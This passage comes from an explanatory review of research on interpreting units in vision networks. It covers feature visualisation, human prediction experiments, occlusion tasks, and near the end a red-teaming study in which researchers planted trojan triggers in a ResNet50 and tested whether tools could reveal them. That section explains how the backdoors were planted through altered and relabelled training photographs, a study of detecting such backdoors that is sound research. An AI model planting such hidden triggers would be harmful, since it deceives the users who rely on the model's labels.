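S_synthetic is the correlation between photographs and optimised images for the same label, S_same is the correlation between photographs with the same label, and S_different is the correlation between photographs with different labels. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and the synthetic cat. The similarity is then (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. A similarity of 1 would mean that the synthetic cat resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 would mean that it resembles one no more closely than an aeroplane photograph does.

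The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The synthetic cat and the photographed cat both produce a high score for "cat", but they activate different units for most of the network. An optimised image is therefore weaker evidence about how the network processes photographs. If the synthetic cat has no sofa, the sofa in a photograph could still have influenced the score, because the network may have computed that score through different units.

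We should not expect even a good optimised image to have a similarity of 1. Photographs of cats are correlated partly because they share backgrounds such as sofas and carpets, so an optimised image without those backgrounds should score lower. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But neither point easily explains a value near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects. The experiment tested only the output units of one older network, using one optimisation method, so the result may not hold for hidden units or newer methods.

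*Feature Accentuation* (2024) used a similar test on a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. The search increases the activation, while a penalty keeps the network's activations in an earlier layer close to those for the original photograph. The resulting images followed paths much like those of photographs. On average, they were even closer to photographs of the same label than those photographs were to each other. This is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the method's design, since the search starts on the photograph's path and the penalty keeps it nearby. The method also keeps much of the photograph's background, so it does not separate the cow from the grass as an image built from noise might.

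Starting the optimisation from a photograph can also mislead viewers. The researchers optimised a photograph of an iguana for "school bus", one of the labels whose scores the iguana lowered most. The photograph changed substantially, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend combining the result with a saliency map, scaled so that it can be blank when the photograph contains nothing relevant.

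Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### Predicting a unit's behaviour from its maximum

Better constraints may bring the paths closer together, but there is a more basic limit on what a reader can infer from a maximum. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a reader with perfect visualisations, who has the images with the highest and lowest possible activations and knows both values. The reader must then predict the activation on any other image.

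If activations range from 0 to 10, a reader who always guesses the midpoint, 5, is never wrong by more than 5. According to the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error if the reader knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, even one trained to minimise its errors on a dataset. Such a reader cannot even be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof works by finding, for any unit, another unit with the same best and worst images but very different behaviour in between. The first two networks in the dumbbell table are a simple example. If both give a score of 0 to an image with neither a dumbbell nor an arm, they agree on the best image, the worst image and both scores. But one gives a dumbbell alone a score of 9, and the other gives it 1. Each network is a weighted sum of two features, so the problem does not come from the complexity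 of deep networks.

The extremes are enough to determine a new activation only under very strong assumptions, such as knowing that the output is constant or that it changes linearly with a single input. If the reader knows a strict enough limit on how quickly the activation can change as the image changes, they can at least tell which extreme a new activation is closer to. An image classifier has many thousands of inputs and usually no such strict limit.

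These worst-case results show that any strategy would fail on some unit, but not how often strategies fail on ordinary units. Readers also know things the theorem leaves out, such as how similar networks behave and which photographs activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining feature visualisations with photographs from the dataset, and using the visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

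### Sampling natural images instead

Zhou and colleagues propose giving up the single best image. In their account, a feature's meaning lies in how it reshapes the distribution of natural images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image in the natural world and s(x) the feature's activation on it. They look for a new distribution q that has a chosen average activation and otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

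q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β is larger when the required activation is higher, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Images that activate the feature become more common, and no image is excluded outright.

The researchers sample from q because its most probable image can be unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. They argue that an optimised image is unrepresentative in the same way. Their formula can also describe the grid of top photographs, because with a fixed dataset and a very large β, it puts nearly all the weight on the few photographs with the highest activations.

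The principle preserves co-occurrence by design. In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, 30 per cent contained grass, 10 per cent contained cows and 9 per cent contained both. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on any photograph with grass and 0 on the rest, and β = 1. The weight of each grassy photograph rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. After reweighting, 76 per cent of images contain grass and 23 per cent contain cows. Cows are more than twice as common as before, although they don't affect the feature's activation. The share of grassy images with cows is still exactly 30 per cent, because the formula multiplies the weights of images with equal activation by the same factor.

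For a weak correlation like this one, a few samples may be enough to prevent a misattribution. The chance that four grassy images all contain cows is less than 1 per cent, so the reader will almost certainly see grass without a cow. Samples help much less with eyes and faces. If 95 per cent of photographs with an eye also show the face, the chance that four images with eyes all show faces is 81 per cent.

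Zhou and colleagues approximate p with a diffusion model and steer each step towards higher activation. They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four human raters judged its images clearer than MACO's, giving them an average score of 2.9 out of 4, compared with 1.9 for MACO. The raters scored how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, so four images of cows on grass could earn a high score even if the feature responds only to grass.

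The researchers acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. The diffusion model also has its own training data. If cows and grass appear together more often in that data than in the studied network's, the samples will exaggerate the correlation.

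## How well can people predict which images activate a unit?

Borowski and colleagues were the first to measure how well people can predict the activations of units inside a network. Earlier studies had only asked people about a network's final output.

### Choosing between two photographs

In the task, the participant sees two query photographs in the middle of the screen, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. Up to nine reference images that activate the unit strongly appear on one side, and up to nine that activate it least appear on the other. The participant decides which query activates the unit strongly and clicks a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they are. There is no time limit, and the correct answer appears after each choice.

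The first experiment tested 10 people who already knew about convolutional networks on 45 channels of InceptionV1. They chose correctly in 92 ± 2 per cent of trials when the references were photographs and in 82 ± 4 per cent when they were synthetic images (margins are two standard errors). Without references, they did little better than guessing. When they chose correctly, they were more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

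The second experiment had 23 participants and varied the number of reference images. When the only reference was one strongly activating image, participants scored 73 per cent if it was a photograph and about 65 per cent if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, they scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. Ten participants were experts, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the lay people. A study this small could miss a modest difference, but it gives no sign that knowing how networks work helps much with this task.

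Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, because they wanted to estimate the best performance people could reach with the images. They took the queries from the two extremes of each channel's activations, so the 92 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

### Right answers from a wrong idea

A participant can choose the right photograph for the wrong reason, as in the example of the cow on grass. The invented figures for eyes and faces given earlier illustrate how rarely the task would expose such a mistake.

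Suppose a unit responds to eyes, but the reader thinks it responds to faces. The strongly activating query always contains an eye, and 95 per cent of photographs with an eye also show the face. Assume that the other query contains neither. In 95 per cent of trials, the reader sees a face in the strongly activating query and picks it. In the other 5 per cent, neither query shows a face, so the reader guesses and is right half the time. The reader scores 97.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes.

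If the queries came from the very highest activations, where 99 per cent of the eyes appear with a face, the mistaken reader would score 99.5 per cent, or one wrong answer in 200 trials. Participants in the first experiment answered only 45 main trials with each type of reference.

The mistake goes unnoticed because the queries come from the same collection as the references, so eyes and faces occur together in both. It matters little for predicting the unit's activation on similar photographs, but a great deal for predicting what the network will do when one appears without the other. To catch the mistake, the queries would have to separate the eye from the face. A later experiment applied this idea by covering parts of photographs.

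This also makes the gap between photographs and synthetic images harder to interpret. Photographs of dogs share faces, lawns and lighting with the query, and participants can match any of these. A synthetic image that showed only an eye would give them less to match, even though it would be a better guide to the cause. Borowski and colleagues consider the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the queries are also photographs, and answer that these explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. That is a fair defence of the task as a test of prediction, but some of the photographs' 10-point lead could still come from companion features. The researchers also say that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

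### Larger networks and harder queries

Researchers had reason to expect networks larger than InceptionV1 to be easier to interpret, since a network with more units has less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used the same task to compare nine networks. These ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million learned weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

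The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose 84 units at random from each network, and about 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and two of them, ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer, scored slightly lower. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images.

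A score of 80 per cent may overstate how well people understand these units, because it depends heavily on the choice of queries. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme queries, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of images do. Yet accuracy fell sharply with photographs and came close to chance with synthetic images. The units that people found easiest with extreme queries were not reliably among the easiest with less extreme ones.

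The researchers checked whether the harder queries came from a separate group of images that activate the unit for a different reason. They found no sign of this, because the activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly. More likely, people who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly often know little about how it responds to other images.

Misattribution may explain part of the drop in accuracy. At the highest activations, the feature that activates the unit and the features that usually occur with it probably appear together in typical, well-framed photographs. At lower activations, the dog may be half hidden or the eye very small, so someone who relies on the face would choose wrongly more often. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and someone who had identified the right feature would also find such photographs harder.

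All these results concern single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoder features. Colin and colleagues, summarising this work in their 2026 study, say that tests on neurons can hide differences between networks because superposition affects some networks more than others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the neurons of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, were less interpretable than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The nine-network comparison therefore shows that scale did not make single units easier to interpret, but it does not show whether scale helped with other kinds of feature.

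### A program that only compares images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing people this way on every unit in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 US dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that solves the same task by comparing images.

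The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers tuned to human judgements. Call the strongly activating references E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻. For a query q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the images in a set E. The program calculates how much more each query resembles the first set than the second:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then turns the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

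p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the strongly activating query and q⁻ the weakly activating one. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ(q⁺) = 0.3. If the similarities for q⁻ are 0.35 and 0.4, Δ(q⁻) = −0.05. Then Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = 0.35, which is above zero, so the program gives the right answer a probability above 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

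The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score comes from about 30 answers. They also used the program to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring units from those in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged. The 236 new participants did best on the units the program had ranked easiest and worst on those it had ranked hardest.

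This is useful for large-scale research. The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. But the program also shows how little the task demands, because it compares whole images without identifying what the unit responds to. A lawn that appears in both the query and the references can raise their similarity whether or not the unit responds to grass.

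The resemblance between images is enough to predict which units people will find easy, so a high score for a unit is weak evidence that people have identified what causes it to activate. They may not be relying on resemblance, though, since two photographs that share the true cause also tend to look alike.

### Solving the task by elimination

Participants can succeed with the wrong theory about a unit, as in the eye-and-face example, or with no theory at all. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and so does one of the two query images, a participant can pick the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues' participants seem to have found weakly activating references useful. Their scores tended to rise when these references were available, and three participants stressed that the images had played an important role in their decisions.

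The poor scores without any references do not rule this out, because that condition also removed the weakly activating images. Colin and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the weakly activating references and replaced only the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These replacements should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50 per cent.

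Participants scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0), over 2,480 trials with 62 people. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, the score was 53.6 per cent (51.3 to 55.9), over 1,840 trials with 46 people. So both results were above chance, and the two networks had different baselines.

This affects the earlier comparison of networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. The table shows these scores corrected in two ways.

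| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with informative references | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Improvement in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| Improvement as a share of what was possible | 58% | 57% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline, as in the third row, and conclude that the ranking reverses. (They report 27 for ViT-B/32.) Another reasonable correction is to divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. If elimination already solves 60 per cent of the trials for ResNet-50, informative references can improve the score by at most 40 points. They improved it by 23, or 58 per cent of what was possible. The same calculation gives 57 per cent for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The claim that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable therefore depends on which correction is used, but both remove most or all of ResNet-50's original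 lead.

Elimination cannot explain all of the earlier results. Participants still scored 73 per cent when Borowski and colleagues showed them a single strongly activating photograph, with no weakly activating ones to help them rule out a query.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and chose the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of it. This gave about 550 to 1,300 different features per network.

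In the first task, participants study the pictures for a feature, then see a new photograph and click where they think the feature appears. The study scores their clicks against a RISE heatmap of that photograph. In the second task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on their practice trials, attention and completion time.

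Scoring the clicks takes some care, because a random click is more likely to hit a feature that covers half the photograph than one that covers a small patch. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the share whose value is no higher than the map's average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

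A click on the coldest part of the map scores close to 0, a click on a point of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest point scores 1. A click on a pixel hotter than 90 per cent of the others scores 0.9 on a diffuse map where half of the pixels are below average, but 0.75 on a concentrated map where 80 per cent are below average.

Clicking at random would not always give a score of 0.5, although Colin and colleagues call the measure chance-anchored. If every pixel is equally likely, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m. This is 0.5 on the diffuse map but 0.35 on the concentrated one, so random clicking would score lower on concentrated features. People also tend to click on objects rather than at random, and photographers tend to put objects in the middle. Testing people who had not seen any references would show how much of the score comes from such habits.

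The click task is better than the forced choice at detecting when a reader confuses what a unit responds to with something that often appears alongside it, but only if the two are in different parts of the photograph. If a unit responds to grass and the reader thinks it responds to cows, the reader will click on the cow and probably score badly. But a reader who mistakes an eye unit for a face unit will click close to the eye, and one who mistakes a fur unit for a dog unit will click on the fur.

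The researchers measured the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity between a participant's description and small crops from the nine strongly activating photographs, measured with CLIP. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model.

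### Results for six vision transformers

Two of the networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all about the same size. The click, plausibility and agreement scores below are medians, and the confidence ratings are averages.

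| Network | Click score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and the networks' performance on standard vision tasks, but with six networks they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

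The clicks were scored against a saliency map, which could itself be wrong. The researchers therefore scored the same clicks against maps from HSIC, another method that alters the image and records the effect. Every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP therefore seem fairly reliable, while the gap between ViT-B and the better foundation models depends a lot on which method produces the map. The two methods could also share errors, since both alter the image.

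The best predictor of a network's scores was locality, the extent to which its features are concentrated in small regions. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with a formula known as Hoyer sparsity:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here x is the list of heatmap values, n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map with four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives H = 1, the most concentrated result, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives H of about 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives H = 0.

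Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A simple explanation is that when a feature is concentrated on a small part of each photograph, the reader can ignore most of what appears alongside it. If the feature covers a dog, the lawn and part of a fence, the reader has to guess what these regions have in common.

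These correlations may be inflated, because the researchers used RISE heatmaps to measure locality, to score the clicks and to choose the crops for plausibility. Of the three, the correlation with agreement is the least likely to be inflated, because the agreement score does not use the heatmaps, although participants did see them. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also looked for a link between concentrated activation and how well people understood individual units, and found no reliable one. The studies differ in their tasks and in what they tested, and a pattern across the averages of six networks may not hold for the features within one of them. Locality is a promising explanation, but it needs testing on more networks.

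### Can readers agree on the wrong answer?

High agreement could mean that people have understood a feature correctly, or that they have all made the same mistake because they saw the same nine photographs. If the photographs all show dogs' faces, most people will probably write "dog's face" even for a feature that responds to eyes, and asking more people won't correct the mistake.

The plausibility measure offers some protection, because each crop covers less than a fifth of the photograph and so leaves out much of the scene. In one example, the researchers compare two descriptions of a feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes", and think the second fits better. Both score 0.312 with whole photographs, but with crops the second scores 0.290 and the first 0.261. Even a crop centred on an eye may show much of the face, though, and CLIP learned from photographs in which eyes and faces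 occur together. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that using an outside model introduces that model's biases and cannot directly establish whether a description captures the feature.

DINOv2 had the opposite problem. Participants were more confident about its features than about those of any other network, yet it had the lowest click score and agreement, and the second-lowest plausibility. Its lead in confidence is small, since the ratings span only 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But people were at least as sure with DINOv2 as with ViT-B, even though they clicked less accurately and their descriptions varied more. Some may have described different aspects of the same feature, but others were probably wrong. Feeling certain about a network is therefore not a reliable sign of having understood it.

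### Branches, water and birds

A small user study by Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested people on features that respond to backgrounds. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on photographs of birds and chose two features, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water. For each feature, participants saw five strongly activating photographs, each overlaid with a 16-cell grid that marked the activation in each cell as low, medium or high. They described the feature, then filled in the grid for ten new photographs.

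The analysis includes 16 of the 21 participants. The researchers excluded the other five because their descriptions were missing or very vague, which probably makes the results look somewhat better. Most participants identified the branches and the water, even though the obvious subject of the photographs was a bird. The grid presumably helped by showing that the activation was often beside the bird rather than on it.

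Some descriptions were less precise. One participant thought the branch feature might relate to the bird's habitat or size, because it was active on the branches and around the bird's body. Another thought the water feature responded to the animal's surroundings. These descriptions fit the five photographs about as well as "branches" or "water" does, because the branches and water are the bird's surroundings in these photographs. But they would lead to different predictions for a bird on a lawn or a lake with no bird.

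Filling in the grids was harder than naming the feature. The average correlation between participants' marks and the actual activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model given only written captions of the cells did better, with correlations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. The study tested only two features and 16 people, so these results are weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

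Participants in the study also sometimes reported the feature where it was absent. The forced choice cannot detect this error because one of its two queries always activates the unit strongly. Six of the new photographs had low activation in every cell, so the right answer was to mark nothing. Only 7 of the 16 participants got all or almost all of these right, and the others made the error more often. Those seven had also written more detailed descriptions.

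## Can people tell which part of an image drives a unit?

Someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how the activation will change when part of the image changes. If a unit responds to eyes, covering the eye in a photograph of a dog on a lawn will reduce the activation a lot, and covering the lawn will hardly affect it. Knowing what strongly activating photographs usually contain is not enough to predict this, because they usually contain both eyes and lawns.

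In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked them which copy activated the unit more strongly.

### Why two copies of one photograph make a harder test

When people choose between two different photographs, they can use anything that usually appears with the feature that drives the unit. When they choose between two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, the subject, background and lighting are the same and can't help them. They have to decide which covered part affects the unit more.

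Suppose a unit responds to grass, and the reader has to choose between two images. The images are either a cow on grass and a city street, or two copies of the cow on grass.

| What the reader believes | Cow on grass or city street | One copy with the cow covered, one with the grass covered |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to grass | Right | Right |
| The unit responds to cows | Right | Wrong |
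| The reader has no idea | Right half the time | Right half the time |

With two copies, a reader who has the wrong idea about which part drives the unit does worse than one who guesses. This makes an average score harder to interpret. A score of 67 per cent could mean that people have the right idea in 34 per cent of trials and guess in the rest, or that they have the right idea in 67 per cent and the wrong one in the rest.

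Like the click task, the test reveals a misattribution only if the feature that drives the unit and the feature that occurs with it are far enough apart in the image. An eye and a face are usually too close together.

### The experiment with InceptionV1

The researchers tested 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. For each channel, they used ten of the photographs that activated it most strongly, out of about 600,000. A program then tried a square of 90 by 90 pixels at every position in each photograph. The square had the average colour of the pixels under it and hid about 16 per cent of the image. The researchers made two copies of each photograph, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where the activation stayed highest.

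Each participant worked under one of five conditions. Four of these provided nine reference images per trial:

- synthetic images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*
- strongly activating photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- strongly activating photographs, blurred everywhere except in the square that kept the activation highest
- no reference images.

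Participants read that a machine "favours" some images, and were asked which copy it would favour more. The instructions did not mention units or activations. Of the 323 people who took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the analysis covers the 250 who passed checks on attention, practice trials and timing. Each answered 18 main trials without feedback. Two of the researchers also answered every trial, as experts.

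Participants chose correctly in 68 ± 4 per cent of trials with synthetic images, 66 to 67 per cent with the other kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3 per cent with no references (margins are two standard errors). Every kind of reference helped, but the differences between the kinds were not statistically significant. If synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's activity, as their proponents argue, they should have had an advantage over the other references in this task. They raised the score by only 8 percentage points over having no references, out of a possible 40.

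Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores. The two experts had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times, but they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

Scores varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference. People did well on a channel in the eighth layer that seems to respond to yellow and black together. For most channels they scored close to chance or just above it, and for one in the second layer they scored clearly below it. This suggests that many people shared a wrong idea about what drove that channel. They may have had this idea before the task, since the kind of reference made little difference for most channels.

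Participants also tended to do better when the choice of square made a larger difference to the activation, relative to that of the original photograph. For example, if the original had an activation of 10 and the two copies had 9 and 4, the relative difference would be (9 − 4) / 10 = 0.5. The relative difference varied widely, even though all the photographs activated their channel strongly. Some of the errors therefore came from trials where the two squares had similar effects on the activation.

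### A preference for the main object

People scored 60 per cent without any information about the unit, so the photographs must have contained clues. To find out what these were, the researchers tested several simple rules. One was to always choose the copy in which the square hid less of the main object. Another was to choose the copy in which the square hid the more uniform area, such as a patch of blue sky. Each rule scored 63 per cent, within about 5 points of the people who had the reference images, although neither rule uses those images.

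The object rule may work better than its 63 per cent score suggests. Three of the researchers marked the main object by hand, but in about a third of the trials they could not identify one clearly, and the analysis replaced those answers with coin tosses. When they instead took a majority vote of the three, the rule scored 70 ± 2 per cent, slightly more than the crowdworkers scored with any kind of reference. This comparison favours the rule, because a majority vote removes some of the errors that each person would make alone. Still, someone could do fairly well on this task by assuming that the main object drives the unit.

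It is less certain that participants did assume this. To compare people's choices trial by trial, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of trials in which two people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two people agree in 70 per cent of trials and chance would produce 50 per cent, κ is 0.4. Two people who are each right 67 per cent of the time, independently, would agree in about 56 per cent of trials, which gives a κ of 0.12.

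Agreement values in the experiment went up to 0.40. Participants agreed with each other more than expected by chance, but they still differed on many trials. Of the simple rules compared, the one closest to their choices keeps the more eye-catching area visible, based on a program that predicts where people look in a photograph. The researchers could not calculate agreement with the object rule because too many trials had no clear main object. The results could therefore reflect a preference for objects or a more general preference for whatever stands out.

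Either preference is a reasonable starting point for a network trained to recognise objects, but it fails when a unit responds to the background. Someone looking for shortcuts the network has learned most needs to get these cases right, and the average score combines them with easier ones. Scoring photographs separately by whether the crucial square lay on the main object would show how much the reference images help people overcome the preference.

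### How this compares with choosing between whole photographs

People scored 66 to 67 per cent with covered photographs, compared with 92 per cent in the 2020 experiment by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues. The difference is not a reliable measure of misattribution, because the earlier experiment tested experts in a laboratory, and gave them feedback and weakly activating references.

A fairer comparison is possible because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the whole-photograph task online, with 260 crowdworkers.

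| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two copies of one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 84% | 66 to 67% |
| Synthetic images | 65% | 68% |

The photographs' lead of 19 points disappeared when both queries showed the same scene, as we would expect if much of the lead came from companion features. This doesn't prove that explanation, because the remaining differences between the tasks could have affected the two kinds of reference unequally. Without references, people did little better than guessing with two different photographs, but scored 60 per cent with two copies of the same one. Relative to these scores, both kinds of reference helped less in the covering task, but the drop was much larger for photographs.

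The researchers point out that a square of fixed size cannot precisely cover the part of the image that matters, and that they tested only a few units in one network. Covering part of a photograph can also make it unlike any image the network was trained on. To check for this, they compared the network's top five labels before and after covering, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8 per cent of the images. This suggests that the network's overall output stayed similar, but a single channel's activation can change a lot while the labels stay the same.

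### Do better synthetic images help?

The synthetic images in the 2021 experiment may have failed because of the method used to make them, which was published in 2017. Fel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with MACO, which fixes the amount of coarse and fine detail in the image. They showed each of 191 people pairs of covered photographs for three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Participants saw synthetic images from the 2017 method, from MACO, or from MACO with the unimportant regions faded out, or they saw no synthetic images.

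Unlike the 2021 experiment, this one used only output units, for labels such as "broccoli" and "peacock". In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as in 2021, and even participants who saw no synthetic images were right 83 per cent of the time. The less harmful square often lay on the background, so people could choose the copy that still showed the object. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same one.

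Fel and colleagues found that, compared with no images, MACO images multiplied people's odds of choosing correctly by about 2.5, or 2.0 with fading (log-odds increases of 0.92 and 0.69). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The reported differences imply a factor of about 1.3 for the 2017 method, which was not a significant improvement over no images. If people had scored 60 per cent without images, these factors would correspond to scores of about 79, 75 and 66 per cent.

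The two studies are therefore more consistent than they first appear. The rise from 60 to 68 per cent in 2021 is an increase in log-odds of about 0.35, compared with an implied 0.26 for the same method in 2023. Both suggest a small benefit, though it was statistically significant only in 2021.

MACO's results are a good reason not to dismiss synthetic images in general. But the study had no condition with photographs, so we can't tell whether MACO images work better than this simplest alternative. It also provides little evidence about hidden units. Someone who recognises broccoli in a synthetic image can choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible, and this will usually be the right choice for a "broccoli" output unit. Because the researchers moved the less harmful square away from the background, the study was also not a good test of whether people can discover that a background matters.

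The analysis also leaves out 17 people who scored significantly below chance. They may have misunderstood the question, but this rule would also exclude anyone who was consistently wrong about what the units respond to. Excluding them is understandable in a comparison of methods, but it makes the data less useful for estimating how often people make this mistake.

Participants found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than VGG16 or ResNet50. The benefit of MACO over the 2017 method did not clearly depend on the network.

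### Naming a cause that researchers planted

Covering part of a photograph shows where the cause is, but not which property of that region matters. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted the causes themselves. They trained a ResNet50 further on ImageNet photographs, some of which they had altered or relabelled, so that it learned to give a wrong label when a particular trigger was present. Security researchers call such a planted association a trojan.

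The 12 triggers were of three kinds, with four of each. The first kind was a small picture pasted into photographs, such as a smiley emoji that led to the label "bullfrog". The second was a change to the style of the whole photograph, such as an elephant-skin texture that led to "ice cream". The third was an object already in the photographs. The researchers relabelled some photographs containing a fork as "cicada", and did the same for apples, sandwiches and donuts, using three other labels.

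The objects are the triggers most like ordinary spurious cues, because the researchers changed only the labels. They were also weaker, producing the planted label in 31 to 43 per cent of test photographs, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for the pasted pictures and styles.

The researchers then used nine methods to make images that might reveal each trigger. Four were forms of feature visualisation. These optimised images for either the label's output unit or ten hidden units that contributed to it, and built each image either from waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, or with a small network that draws the picture. The fifth, TABOR, reconstructs small triggers. The other four searched for a patch that produces the label when pasted into other photographs. One of these, SNAFUE, selected patches of real photographs that the network represented most like the patches SNAFUE had optimised.

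For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind and over all 12.

| Method | Pasted pictures | Objects | Styles | All 12 |
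|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output unit, built from waves | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Output unit, drawn by a small network | 62 | 45 | 6 | 37 |
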